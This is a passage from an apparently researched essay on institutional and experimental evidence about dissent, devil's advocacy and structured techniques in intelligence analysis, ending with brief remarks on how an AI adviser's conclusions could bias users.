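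No surviving record shows that Colby made a decision. From 1977 a panel of senior outsiders reviewed major products, partly as devil's advocates. In 1982 it concluded that devil's advocacy had a mixed record but was worth trying on one or two subjects. Davis recounts that after Iraq surprised the agencies by invading Kuwait in 1990, the CIA's head of analysis, Doug MacEachin, traced the error to an assumption that Iraq needed years to recover from its war with Iran. Analysts shared this assumption so widely that they rarely examined it. MacEachin told them to state such "linchpin" assumptions openly, along with the signs that would show one had failed.

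In 1998 India's new government tested nuclear weapons, as it had promised in its election campaign, and the agencies also failed to foresee this. Two further reviews asked for more alternative analysis. One, by the CIA's inspector general, blamed the pressure on analysts to be quick, concise and decisive. By then the agencies had known roughly what to do for 25 years, but they lacked the time to do it and managers who wanted it done.

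### The Israeli and Dutch offices

Israel built the office that Colby's staff had only proposed. After the 1973 war, an official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, found that military intelligence had ample warning but explained it away because it firmly believed that Egypt would not fight without stronger air power. Military intelligence then set up a control department nicknamed *Ipcha Mistabra*, roughly "the opposite is more likely" in Aramaic. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security*, the office was meant to check the quality of assessments and encourage openness to dissent.

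By 2023 the devil's advocate unit in Israeli military intelligence consisted of one civilian and a few reservists, according to *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre funded by the US government. The prevailing belief was now that Hamas, which governed Gaza, wanted quiet there and lacked the means for a large ground attack.

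The unit's head challenged that belief in papers he circulated on 21 and 26 September 2023, at a strategic assessment session on the 26th, and before the head of military intelligence on the 27th. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays this from a television report on a letter he wrote in December. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, because Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and Hamas's rival, the Palestinian Authority, was recovering. On 7 October Hamas attacked, killing at least 1,195 people and abducting 251, by the Combating Terrorism Center's count.

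His account comes from a letter he wrote after the event, when he had a reputation to defend, although he says the papers went to all the senior decision makers, who could contradict him. He expected a confrontation soon, but the published account gives no date and does not mention an invasion by thousands of fighters, so a general who fully believed him might still have prepared for another round of rocket fire.

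Other people had the missing details. Israeli intelligence had a captured Hamas plan for a mass assault, which it called Jericho Wall. A sergeant in the signals intelligence unit reported that Hamas was rehearsing such a plan, but a senior officer dismissed the scenario as completely imaginary. Border sentries, mostly young women, reported that men with maps were examining the fence more and more often. According to Hanauer and Connell, a commander threatened one sentry with a court-martial if she kept talking about "nonsense".

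Assigned and authentic dissent therefore both failed in the same weeks, for partly different reasons. The unit head could address the most senior people in the country, but the argument he later described was based on diplomacy. The sergeant and the sentries had seen the preparations themselves but could not get past their own superiors. An advocate with a proper staff might have sought out people like them and presented what they knew to the generals.

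Hanauer and Connell conclude that the leaders were unwilling to be persuaded, and that it is unclear whether any level of resources for the unit would have changed that. The first known request from a senior leader for an alternative analysis of Gaza came in the early hours of 7 October, when the chief of staff asked military intelligence to re-examine its information on the assumption that Hamas might want war. Hanauer and Connell also argue that training in structured techniques would have given analysts tools to resist the conventional wisdom. That is plausible, but the officers who read the analysis needed to resist it more than the analysts did.

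The Netherlands' military intelligence service created a devil's advocate in 2008, with a small team, full access to information and a direct line to the service's director. Claver's *The Devil's Advocate within Dutch military intelligence* describes dozens of reviews a year early on, some of them using scenarios or competing hypotheses. The team discusses its findings with the analysts and keeps a written record. It tests whether an assessment's reasoning is coherent rather than trying to prove the assessment wrong. This makes it closer to an auditor than to a devil's advocate in the strict sense, so the complaint about play-acting mostly doesn't apply.

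Analysts still resisted. As the team moved from reviewing papers to reviewing how departments worked, some analysts began to treat it as a management inspection rather than peer criticism. Claver credits the office's survival to steady support from the service's leaders. He also thinks reviewing written assessments is no longer enough, because so much of the work now happens in automated systems. The team has started to examine data, models and algorithms as well.

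*Devil's Advocacy within Dutch military intelligence (2008-2020)*, an evaluation published by Claver and van de Meeberg in 2021, found that the office gives managers valuable feedback on the service's collection and analysis and on what its customers think of them. But Claver himself holds the post of Devil's Advocate, and managers can value feedback that doesn't make judgments more accurate. The Dutch case is good evidence that such an office can last, though it is much harder to say whether it has prevented an error.

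### Team B

In 1976 the CIA ran three exercises in competitive analysis, which come closer to a controlled comparison than anything else in this history. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, had asked for them the year before. Critics of détente, the policy of easing relations with Moscow, thought the agencies were underestimating Soviet nuclear forces, and the board wanted someone else to look at the evidence. CIA director William Colby put off the request, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to it.

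In each exercise the A team consisted of government analysts who were already updating the annual estimate of Soviet strategic forces. Bush and a committee of the board picked outsiders for the B team. One pair of teams examined Soviet air defences and another examined the accuracy of Soviet missiles. Both of these B teams worked constructively with the government analysts and attracted no publicity. The third B team, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet strategic objectives and produced a long polemic aimed at discrediting the A team. Someone soon leaked it, which angered Bush and gave opponents of détente new material to use against the policy.

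All three exercises had the same sponsor, format and year, so something else must explain their different results. One difference is the kind of question each was asked. A missile's accuracy is a physical quantity, so two teams that disagree about it can use the flight-test data to find where their calculations differ. But almost any evidence can be made to fit a theory about what Soviet leaders ultimately wanted. For example, Pipes's team found no sign that the Soviet navy had a working way to detect submarines without using sound, and suggested that the absence of evidence might mean the Soviets had already deployed one.

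The membership differed too. Pipes and his colleagues were authentic dissenters who meant what they wrote, but the organisers had recruited them from one side of a political argument, so they were unlikely to report that the A team had been too alarmist. Many people outside government also wanted to use a report on Soviet objectives, while few were waiting for one on air defences. Because the three differences occurred together, the episode can't show which of them caused the damage. The good behaviour of the two quieter B teams also doesn't show that their conclusions were right.

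The episode gave the method a bad name, but the agencies kept using it. Davis reports that CIA analysts used it more often after the reviews of 1998 and 1999. A 2009 handbook of analytic techniques still included it. Heuer, who devised ACH, thought the structured debates the agencies taught were useful, but he objected to calling them Team A/Team B because the name reminded him of "predictable failure and entrenched warfare". Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, treats the pressure on Soviet estimates in the 1970s as politicisation, in which leaders make the desired answer obvious without ordering it. An agency that picks its challengers for their known opinions can also signal the answer it wants, while appearing to welcome dissent.

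### The Red Cell and the compound in Abbottabad

Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the director of central intelligence, George Tenet, ordered the CIA to set up a red cell to "think unconventionally" about the whole range of the agency's subjects. It was working within days. Tenet wanted its papers to provoke thought rather than give the agency's authoritative view. This solved one of the problems of 1974, because the White House did not have to wonder which of two official judgments to believe.

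The unit was small, stood outside the main analytic offices, and chose its own subjects, which are roughly the features that managers had found tolerable in 1974. A report from March 2003 on exploiting the idea of exile for Saddam Hussein is numbered 107, which suggests about six papers a month. A companion memorandum covered what might happen if he accepted. Two papers from 2010 later leaked. One was about what would follow if foreigners came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism, and the other described the risk of relying on European voters' apathy to keep allied troops in Afghanistan.

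There is little evidence that the Red Cell's papers improved decisions. Former officials speak well of the unit, and it has continued since the director who created it left, but it is almost impossible to measure the effect of a paper meant to provoke thought. The Red Cell was a year old when the agencies wrote their estimate of Iraq's weapons, which was badly wrong. This is weak evidence against the Red Cell, because a unit that is free to write about anything doesn't have to examine the judgment that most needs scrutiny.

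The favourite success story for independent review is the 2011 assessment that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. CIA analysts had followed a courier there, but nobody had a photograph of bin Laden or a recording of his voice. Before President Obama decided whether to send troops, officials had several groups test the case. Finally, the National Counterterrorism Center assembled a few analysts, most of whom had not worked on it. They considered other explanations, such as the compound belonging to a different fugitive, and reportedly found none that fitted the evidence better.

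The people involved gave very different probabilities. They later told journalists that the CIA's lead analyst on the case had put the figure at about 95 per cent, the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, at about 60, and the most sceptical of the late reviewers at about 40. Morell told Obama that the gap did not come from different information. Analysts who had spent years disrupting terrorist plots were confident, while those who had lived through the Iraq estimate were not. Morell thought the circumstantial case for Iraqi weapons had been stronger. Obama treated the odds as roughly even and sent the troops.

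The Strategy Bridge's *Advocatus Diaboli*, a review of Micah Zenko's 2015 book *Red Team*, repeats the remark that officials had "red-teamed to death" the Abbottabad raid. It contrasts the raid with the 1998 bombing of the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, which was not red-teamed. The review concedes that Zenko chose his cases to persuade rather than to test. On a strict measure of accuracy, the Abbottabad reviewers did badly, because bin Laden was there and their independent look moved the estimate away from the truth. A forecast of 95 per cent that he was there has a Brier score of 0.0025, and a forecast of 40 per cent has a score of 0.36, where lower is better.

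One event does not show that the review was a mistake. The evidence was circumstantial, and 60 per cent may well have been a better reading of it than 95. The review was also useful to Obama whichever way the probabilities moved. He learned that informed people differed widely, mainly over how much to trust a circumstantial case, and that even the most doubtful of them thought this was the best lead in years. If one accepts his apparent view of the stakes, the raid was worth attempting at 40 per cent as well as at 95, so he did not have to resolve the disagreement.

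### The Iraq estimate

The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons recorded disagreement the way defenders of formal dissent recommend. Agencies that disagreed with the majority explained why in writing, in a document meant for the president and Congress. They were right on the points they disputed, but the United States still invaded five months later.

| Judgment in the estimate | Agencies that objected | What inspectors found after the invasion |
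|---|---|---|
| Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme | State | The programme had ended in 1991 |
| It wanted aluminium tubes for enriching uranium | State, Energy | The tubes were for artillery rockets |
| It was developing drones probably meant to spread biological agents | Air Force | The drones were most likely for reconnaissance |
| It had biological weapons, and mobile plants to make them | None | No weapons and no such plants |
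| It had stocks of chemical weapons | None | Only old, abandoned munitions |

The dispute over aluminium tubes was the most technical of these. Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength tubes, and the CIA believed they were rotors for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to separate the kind used in bombs. People who had built centrifuges worked for the Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear laboratories, and they thought the tubes were poorly suited to that use. But the tubes matched the dimensions and alloy of a rocket that Iraq already made. The State Department's intelligence bureau accepted the Energy Department's analysis and went further, writing that the evidence did not add up to a compelling case that Iraq had an integrated programme to acquire nuclear weapons.

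In the table, agencies objected mostly where they had some expertise of their own, as Energy did on centrifuges and the Air Force did on drones. None objected to the claim about biological weapons, for which nearly all the agencies relied on the same source, an Iraqi engineer in Germany whom the Americans knew as Curveball. He described factories on trucks that made germ weapons. German intelligence questioned him and passed on summaries, which the US Defense Intelligence Agency used to circulate about a hundred reports. The CIA did not interview him before the war. Years later, he admitted that he had made the story up.

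A hundred reports looked like a great deal of evidence, and a few other sources seemed to confirm them. One of those sources was a defector whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had already identified as a fabricator, in a notice that the estimate's drafters missed. This is an example of the false corroboration described earlier. The agencies were free to dissent on biological weapons, and the procedure for recording a dissent worked, but they had no independent basis for one.

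The correct dissents changed nothing, partly because they were incomplete. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed, on weaker evidence, that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme. The State Department doubted the nuclear programme but accepted the rest of the estimate. A senator who accepted every dissent in the estimate would still have concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

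The format also worked against the dissenters. Most agencies took one side and one or two took the other, which made the disagreement look like a vote, and a count of agencies doesn't show that Energy, one of the dissenters, employs the centrifuge builders. A reader who weighted the opinions by knowledge of centrifuges would have given Energy's the most weight.

Public accounts also weakened or omitted the dissents. An unclassified paper released that month stated only that most specialists believed one thing about the tubes and some believed another, without identifying the second group. Curlee points out that claims about the tubes and Curveball's fabrications reached the public while dissents stayed classified. She also describes a Pentagon office that passed raw reports to senior officials outside the normal channels, so dissenting analysts could not comment on them.

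The estimate also came late. The vice president had said in August 2002 that there was no doubt about Iraq's weapons. Senators asked for the estimate in September, the agencies wrote it in about three weeks, and Congress voted to authorise war about ten days after they finished. By most accounts only a handful of senators read the full document. Quite possibly even a perfect estimate would not have stopped the war, in which case the failure of dissent to stop it is weak evidence about the value of dissent.

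### What the law and Directive 203 require

In December 2004, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which created a director of national intelligence to oversee all the agencies. The act requires the director to have a process for ensuring that agencies conduct alternative analysis of the information and conclusions in their products, "as appropriate". According to *IC Analytic Standards*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), it also requires someone to be responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is timely, objective and independent of political considerations. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) traces these provisions more to Iraq than to 11 September, because many in Washington believed that analysts had shaped the Iraq estimate to suit the White House.

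The presidential commission on the Iraq failure, usually called the WMD Commission, went further in its March 2005 report, calling for a formal system of competitive and even openly contrarian analysis by groups that "must be licensed to be troublesome". With Team B in mind, it added that these groups must do more than take a harder line than everyone else.

Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2007, set a writing standard for the agencies. Analysts were to include alternative analysis where appropriate and use structured techniques as far as possible. A new version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, replaced it in January 2015. It has since had technical amendments, and the director approved the standards again in June 2023. Under this version, products should "identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses", especially for judgments with significant uncertainty and for unlikely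 events that would have a large impact. Analysts should also name indicators that would make an alternative more or less likely. Agencies must train their analysts in the standards every year, and an ombudsman hears complaints about bias and politicisation.

Reviewers can grade products against this requirement, but it covers what the product says and doesn't require anyone to disagree. The analyst who thinks X will attack also writes the paragraph on why X might be bluffing. She can satisfy the directive with an alternative that she doesn't believe and has barely examined, and an AI assistant can now write it for her in seconds. RAND researchers cited by Hanauer and Connell found that products using structured techniques covered a broader range of outcomes. That breadth is useful, but it doesn't show that the products were more accurate.

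The directive also leaves the job of challenging analysis to everybody, as the managers of 1974 preferred. In 2011 the director of national intelligence abolished the post of national intelligence officer for warning, on the grounds that all analysts are responsible for warning in their own areas. Hanauer and Connell report that analysts receive little or no training in warning. Curlee and Feinberg judge that Directive 203 brought modest gains, mainly because its common vocabulary for probabilities made agencies' products easier to compare. They note that the directive's underlying ideas differ little from those in a 1949 book by Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis.

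### Pressure on analysts in 2025 and 2026

Early in 2025 the White House asked the National Intelligence Council, which produces the national estimates, whether Venezuela's government had sent the criminal gang Tren de Aragua into the United States. A finding that it had would have supported the administration's use of an eighteenth-century law to deport alleged members. The council concluded that the government had not directed the gang's entry. According to Curlee, who passed on the request as a National Security Council official, the chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, pressed the council's acting chair to "rethink" the conclusion. He stood by it, and in May Gabbard removed him and another senior analyst.

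In August 2025, Gabbard revoked the security clearances of 37 current and former officials. Analysts need a clearance to do their work, whether for the government or its contractors. The administration also dismissed the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency after the agency's assessments of bomb damage in Iran contradicted the president. The CIA retracted 19 finished intelligence reports, on subjects such as white-nationalist terrorism, that its director said had not met standards of objectivity.

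Curlee is a participant and an open critic, and the administration describes the same events as an end to politicised intelligence. Some of the administration's complaints have substance. The CIA's review of the assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election found that the schedule was rushed and that the drafters had included an unverified dossier over senior analysts' objections, which is a case of managers overriding dissent. Curlee accepts that these were real problems, but she objects to the punishments and to the grand jury investigation of a former CIA director that followed.

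In June 2026 the cuts reached the council's own staff under Bill Pulte, the acting director of national intelligence, though accounts differ. Curlee and Feinberg report that he dismissed at least 21 of the council's career staff and fired the head of the office above it. CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* (2026) gives a milder account of the cuts in the director's office, citing a source who said the people affected had no tasks or outdated ones. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function*, also reports officers returning to their home agencies, and a senior official on leave. An analyst sent back to her home agency keeps her job, but the council loses someone who could have argued over the wording of an estimate.

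None of this required a change in the rules. Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty* noted in the first months of the campaign that no related law had changed. The CIA justified its retractions by appealing to analytic standards. Directive 203 requires analysts to assess plausible alternatives, but an analyst who is afraid to raise one can decide that it isn't plausible.

The Tren de Aragua judgment was the council's own finding, which a policymaker disliked, and not a minority view inside the agencies. But the lesson analysts draw from it probably applies to minority views too. Curlee argues that the main harm will be warnings that nobody delivers. That is very hard to check, since an analyst who keeps a doubt to herself leaves no record of it, and no one has published a count.

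An assistant can't remove this cause of silence. It could show the unwelcome hypothesis to every analyst who asked, but each could still delete it. Some proposals for preserving alternatives might make the silence worse. The searchable log that The Cipher Brief recommends would keep each hypothesis an analyst considered, and Pfaff's audit logs would keep the analyst's prompts. The CIA reopened the Russia assessment about eight years after its analysts wrote it. An analyst who remembers that may prefer not to type her doubts into a system that keeps them.

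## Experiments on dissent between people, without AI

No agency has written the same estimate both with and without a challenger, but psychologists can run a similar comparison by giving many groups the same problem and putting a dissenter in some of them. The participants are often students who have just met and will not have to defend their answers to policymakers. However, the experimenters control what each person hears and, in many studies, know the right answer.

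### Assigned and authentic dissent

Early results on assigned dissent came from business schools and were encouraging. In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had 120 MBA students work on a business case in small groups. Some groups talked until they agreed. Others used devil's advocacy, in which some members criticised a plan that the rest had drafted, or dialectical inquiry, in which the critics also had to offer a rival plan. Both methods produced better recommendations than consensus did, but the consensus groups were more satisfied and more eager to keep working together. In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) found that groups using either method also wrote better recommendations than their members did, on average, when working alone.

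Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments found that devil's advocacy worked better than giving people an expert's plan without criticism. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counts 52 studies since 1969 and also concludes that the experiments favour devil's advocacy. Case and field studies, which mostly involve practising managers instead of students, support dialectical inquiry.

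These studies mostly compare an assigned critic with no critic. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, wanted to know how an assigned critic compares with someone who really disagrees. She describes two experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In the first, begun in 1998, four people sat at a partitioned table and used computers to discuss how much compensation an injured person should get for pain and suffering. Nemeth had picked a case in which everyone would favour a low sum. Each participant believed she was reading the other three people's messages, but the experimenters had written them all in advance. Two of the supposed colleagues agreed with her. The third either agreed too or argued for a high sum. When the third argued for a high sum, the participant learned either that this was the person's own opinion or that the experimenter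 had asked for a devil's advocate, but the arguments were identical in both cases.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced an authentic dissenter had more ideas of their own and considered both sides. The devil's advocate instead led participants to come up with more reasons for the low sum they already favoured, which helped them to convince themselves.

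The second experiment, published in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether a better devil's advocate could match a real dissenter. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice typed the same objections in every condition. When she played devil's advocate, the others either didn't know her real opinion, knew she disagreed with what she was arguing, or knew she agreed with it. These variations made no difference. People proposed more solutions, and more creative ones, only when she seemed to be dissenting without having been asked.

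The advocate who was known to believe her case had no effect, even though her disagreement was evidence against the consensus. So a role-player's weakness can't be fully explained by a lack of such evidence, which was the problem with the devil's advocates proposed in 1974. Nemeth suggests, both here and in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that people know a role-player is acting even when the words match her beliefs, and that they can't hope to change the mind of someone who is playing a part. Courage probably matters as well. A person who objects unasked shows how strongly she holds her view by risking annoying everyone in the room, whereas someone the experimenter has asked to object risks very little, whatever she believes.

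Neither experiment shows that dissent made anyone more accurate, because there is no correct sum for pain and suffering, and a longer list of solutions may contain no better ones. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied how groups look for information, which is closer to an analyst's work. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members had privately favoured the same option, and in others one member had favoured a different one. Some groups of each type also used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already like, and real disagreement reduced this tendency more than the devil's advocate did, partly by making people less confident.

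An agency can use both real dissent and an assigned devil's advocate. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied how far groups kept backing a losing option as they made a series of decisions about dividing money between two options. The tendency weakened in groups that had both a real difference of opinion and an assigned advocate. Perhaps the advocate makes it easier for the real dissenter to speak, but the experiment doesn't establish why the combination worked.

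The business-school results and Nemeth's are mostly compatible, because the experiments used different comparison groups. An assigned critic can improve a written plan and still help less than someone who really holds the dissenting view. The results conflict on whether an assigned critic can do harm. Nemeth's first experiment suggests that one can, if the people listening spend the session rehearsing arguments for their own position.

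### What a group knows and never says

Nemeth thinks dissent helps even when the dissenter is wrong. It should help more when the dissenter has seen something the others haven't, like the Israeli sergeant who reported Hamas's rehearsals. Psychologists study this situation with a *hidden profile task*, an experiment in which a group can find the right choice only if its members share facts that each holds alone.

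Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked groups of three students to choose one of four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. Each candidate had ten attributes, such as being able to concentrate for long periods (good) or being known as a know-it-all (bad). Each group member received a sheet listing only six of each candidate's attributes.

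| | What each member saw | What the three knew between them |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates A, B and D, each | 4 good, 2 bad | 4 good, 6 bad |
| Candidate C | 3 good, 3 bad | 7 good, 3 bad |

C is clearly the best pilot, but he looks like the worst on every individual sheet. All three members know every strength of A, B and D, while each of these candidates' weaknesses are divided among the members, two to a person. All three also know C's three weaknesses and one of his strengths, but his other six strengths are divided among them. When the researchers gave people all forty attributes, 87 per cent chose C. When they gave people one of the partial sheets, 11 per cent did.

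The students studied their sheets for 25 minutes, gave them back, and privately recorded their choice of candidate. The experimenters used those choices to put the students into groups, and told each group that its members held different facts and that one candidate was clearly the best. Each group then talked until it was unanimous.

| Before the discussion | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
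| They disagreed, but nobody preferred C | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one preferred C | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| All three had seen all forty attributes | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Groups did better when their members were wrong in different ways than when they were all wrong in the same way. Disagreement made groups talk longer (26 minutes on average, against 15 for groups that agreed from the start) and bring up more of the facts (71 per cent, against 54). One group that agreed mentioned no facts at all. Its members compared their preferences, found that they matched, and ended the discussion. Groups with one dissenter succeeded about as often as groups split three ways, so the amount of disagreement didn't matter much.

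A group choosing at random would pick C 25 per cent of the time, so at 26 per cent, disagreement among people who were all wrong only brought groups back up to chance. The difference from 7 per cent was also only just statistically significant. And the experimenters couldn't control who preferred C, so the people who did may have been better judges of pilots to begin with.

An earlier attempt to show the same thing had failed. Stasser and Titus, who invented the task in 1985, found that 83 per cent of groups chose the best candidate when everyone had all the facts and 18 per cent did when the facts were scattered among members. They also gave some groups information meant to split them into two factions. Those groups did no better: 12 per cent chose the best candidate, against 24 per cent of groups meant to agree. The factions may often not have formed, because information sheets influence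 preferences only loosely. The 2006 experiment therefore sorted people by their actual preferences.

Groups consistently make worse decisions when the facts are scattered among their members. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) pooled 65 studies and found that such groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision. Even when Lightle, Kagel and Arkes gave each attribute a numerical rating and paid people for choosing the best candidate, groups chose that candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

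Lu and colleagues also found that groups that discussed more of their unshared facts made better decisions. The correlation was 0.56, which is large for social psychology, according to Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*. But getting groups to share more facts doesn't always improve their decisions. In *Information sampling and group decision making* (2006), each member of a group had to argue for a different candidate. The groups shared more facts, but Nicholson and colleagues note that their decisions were no better. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, by Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but also had more personal friction. Based on similar experiments, the researchers expected a smaller benefit where the best option is harder to see.

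Groups can choose wrongly even after everyone has heard all the facts, because people judge a new fact partly by whether it suits the candidate they already like. Nicholson and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly half of groups would still choose wrongly after a complete exchange of information.

Learning what other people have concluded makes this worse. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010), whose work Nicholson and colleagues also describe, showed some participants the preferences of invented group members. Of those who saw the preferences, 28 per cent found the best option, compared with 61 per cent of those who saw none. Performance suffered even when one of the invented members preferred the right answer. Among groups that met face to face, 40 per cent found the best option when they exchanged facts before preferences, and 7 per cent when they exchanged preferences first. The coordination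 meeting over Country X also puts preferences first, because each agency arrives with its probability already in a draft.

Nicholson and colleagues tested their own remedy, which was to ask groups to imagine that their choice had turned out badly and explain why. This lets people criticise a decision without opposing whoever proposed it. In a hiring task, it improved both the exchange of information and the decisions.

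### When people see one another's estimates

Agencies often exchange numbers with only a few of the reasons behind them. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, tested the effect of sharing numbers alone. They asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about topics such as population density and crime, paid them for accuracy, and let them answer each question five times. Between rounds, some students saw no information about the others' answers, some saw the average, and some saw every answer. Students who saw the average or every answer gave increasingly similar answers, without a matching gain in the group's accuracy. They also became more confident. The true value often ended up near the edge of the narrowed range of answers or outside it, so the range would have misled anyone who used it to judge uncertainty.

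Other experiments found that influence helped. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) had more than a thousand people make estimates in online networks. The group's average improved when everyone had equal influence, because people with good first estimates tended to revise them less and so pulled the others towards the truth. When one person was at the centre of the network, the result depended on whether that person was right.

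Discussion seems to improve accuracy more than seeing other people's numbers does. Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked an audience of about 5,000 in Buenos Aires general-knowledge questions, first individually and then in groups of five that had to agree on an answer. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. In a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence agencies' research arm, Mellers and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to answer questions about world politics alone or in teams, and the teams forecast better.

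People could explain themselves in both of these studies, but not in the Zurich one. The Buenos Aires groups also deliberated separately, so a bad argument accepted at one table didn't reach the others. This is a point in favour of competitive analysis, where people argue freely within their own team but not with the other team until both have finished.

Discussion can make a group's members more accurate on average, yet their agreement may still be a poor sign that they are right. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) analysed 100 groups of people who had discussed the Wason task, a puzzle about which of four cards one must turn over to test a rule. Discussion made members more accurate on average in 41 to 77 per cent of groups, depending on the scoring, and less accurate in 4 per cent under one scoring and 18 per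 cent under another. Twenty-four groups ended in full agreement, eleven on the right cards and thirteen on wrong ones.

### Do structured techniques work?

Analysis of competing hypotheses is meant to let an analyst challenge her own thinking without a dissenter, by scoring the evidence against every explanation on her list. Agencies have taught structured techniques like this for years, but until fairly recently hardly anyone had tested whether they help.

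For the RAND Corporation study *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce interviewed managers and analysts in 2014. They found no agency that routinely measured how often its analysts used structured techniques or what difference the techniques made. They also read 63 finished products from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Intelligence Council. Only 18 showed signs of a structured technique, most often alternative scenarios, and none visibly used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Some analysts may have filled in an ACH table and left it out of the product, but many told the interviewers that structured techniques took too long.

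The experiments that Artner and colleagues found were old, and their results were mixed. In a study from 2000, structured hypothesis testing made military analysts much more accurate on one problem but hardly more accurate on another. In 2004, researchers at the Mitre Corporation found that ACH reduced *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but only in people who were not intelligence professionals.

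More rigorous experiments followed, and they found little benefit from ACH and some signs of harm. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, took analysts from a single training cohort, taught some of them ACH, and gave everyone a problem with a calculable answer. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probabilities were slightly less accurate than the untrained group's. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned fifty analysts to use ACH or not, and found mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias and some signs that it made judgments less consistent. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) gave 227 people evidence from sources of varying reliability, and those who used ACH did no better on tests of whether their probabilities were consistent with one another. Whitesmith (2019) found no significant reduction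 from ACH in confirmation bias or in the undue influence of what an analyst reads first or last.

None of these later experiments found that ACH made judgments more accurate. Several share researchers and use similar tasks, so together they are weaker evidence than four independent experiments would be.

The method's arithmetic may be partly to blame. In its simple form, ACH ignores evidence that is consistent with every hypothesis, such as the tanks moving to X's border. But if X moves tanks before 90 per cent of its attacks and during 30 per cent of its exercises, the movement triples the odds of an attack relative to an exercise. An analyst who marks it C, for consistent, under both hypotheses loses that information. Counting inconsistencies also gives the same weight to a report that strongly contradicts a hypothesis and one that fits it slightly badly. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020)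 found that ACH didn't help people deal with pieces of evidence that depend on each other, which was the problem with the hundred reports from Curveball.

Heuer and Pherson, whom Artner and colleagues quote, defend the techniques by arguing that one has "face validity" if it was designed to avoid a proven flaw in human thinking and appears to do so. Devil's advocacy also had face validity until Nemeth measured what people were thinking while they listened to a devil's advocate. A better defense is that most of the experiments tested individuals on short, artificial problems, whereas agencies use ACH in teams, over days or weeks, on evidence that isn't neatly quantified. The trained analysts in the 2019 experiment also skipped some of the steps, so ACH might work if done properly, but analysts on a deadline are unlikely to be more diligent than analysts in an experiment.

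The defence I would expect to hold up best concerns disagreement.

An ACH table shows colleagues exactly which cells they disagree on, such as the one on whether a bluffer would send blood to field hospitals. The experiments scored individuals' probability estimates and did not test whether the tables helped people argue.

Simple statistics did far better than the technique. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami took the probabilities their analysts had already given and corrected them in two steps. The first, *coherentising*, makes each analyst's probabilities add up to 100 per cent. If an analyst gives attack 60 per cent, bluff 40 and exercise 30, and exactly one of the three must be true, the total is 30 points too high. Taking 10 points off each gives 50, 30 and 20. The second step averages the corrected numbers across analysts. Together the steps cut the average error by 61 per cent, with no training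 or extra work for the analysts.

An agency that cared only about accurate probabilities would therefore do better to average its analysts' estimates than to teach them ACH. But an average leaves out the analysts' reasons, so the minister would not learn that one of them had noticed the blood. Averaging, which had the best results here, also relies on analysts making different mistakes, so shared advice could weaken it.

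### What may carry over to an AI adviser

Hearing conclusions first probably also does damage when they come from an AI. The colleagues whose preferences misled people in the 2010 experiment were invented, so the effect doesn't depend on wanting to please someone in the room. An assistant that opens with "an attack is likely" and then lists the evidence puts its user in much the same position. It might do less harm if it presented the evidence and waited for the user's view before giving its conclusion.

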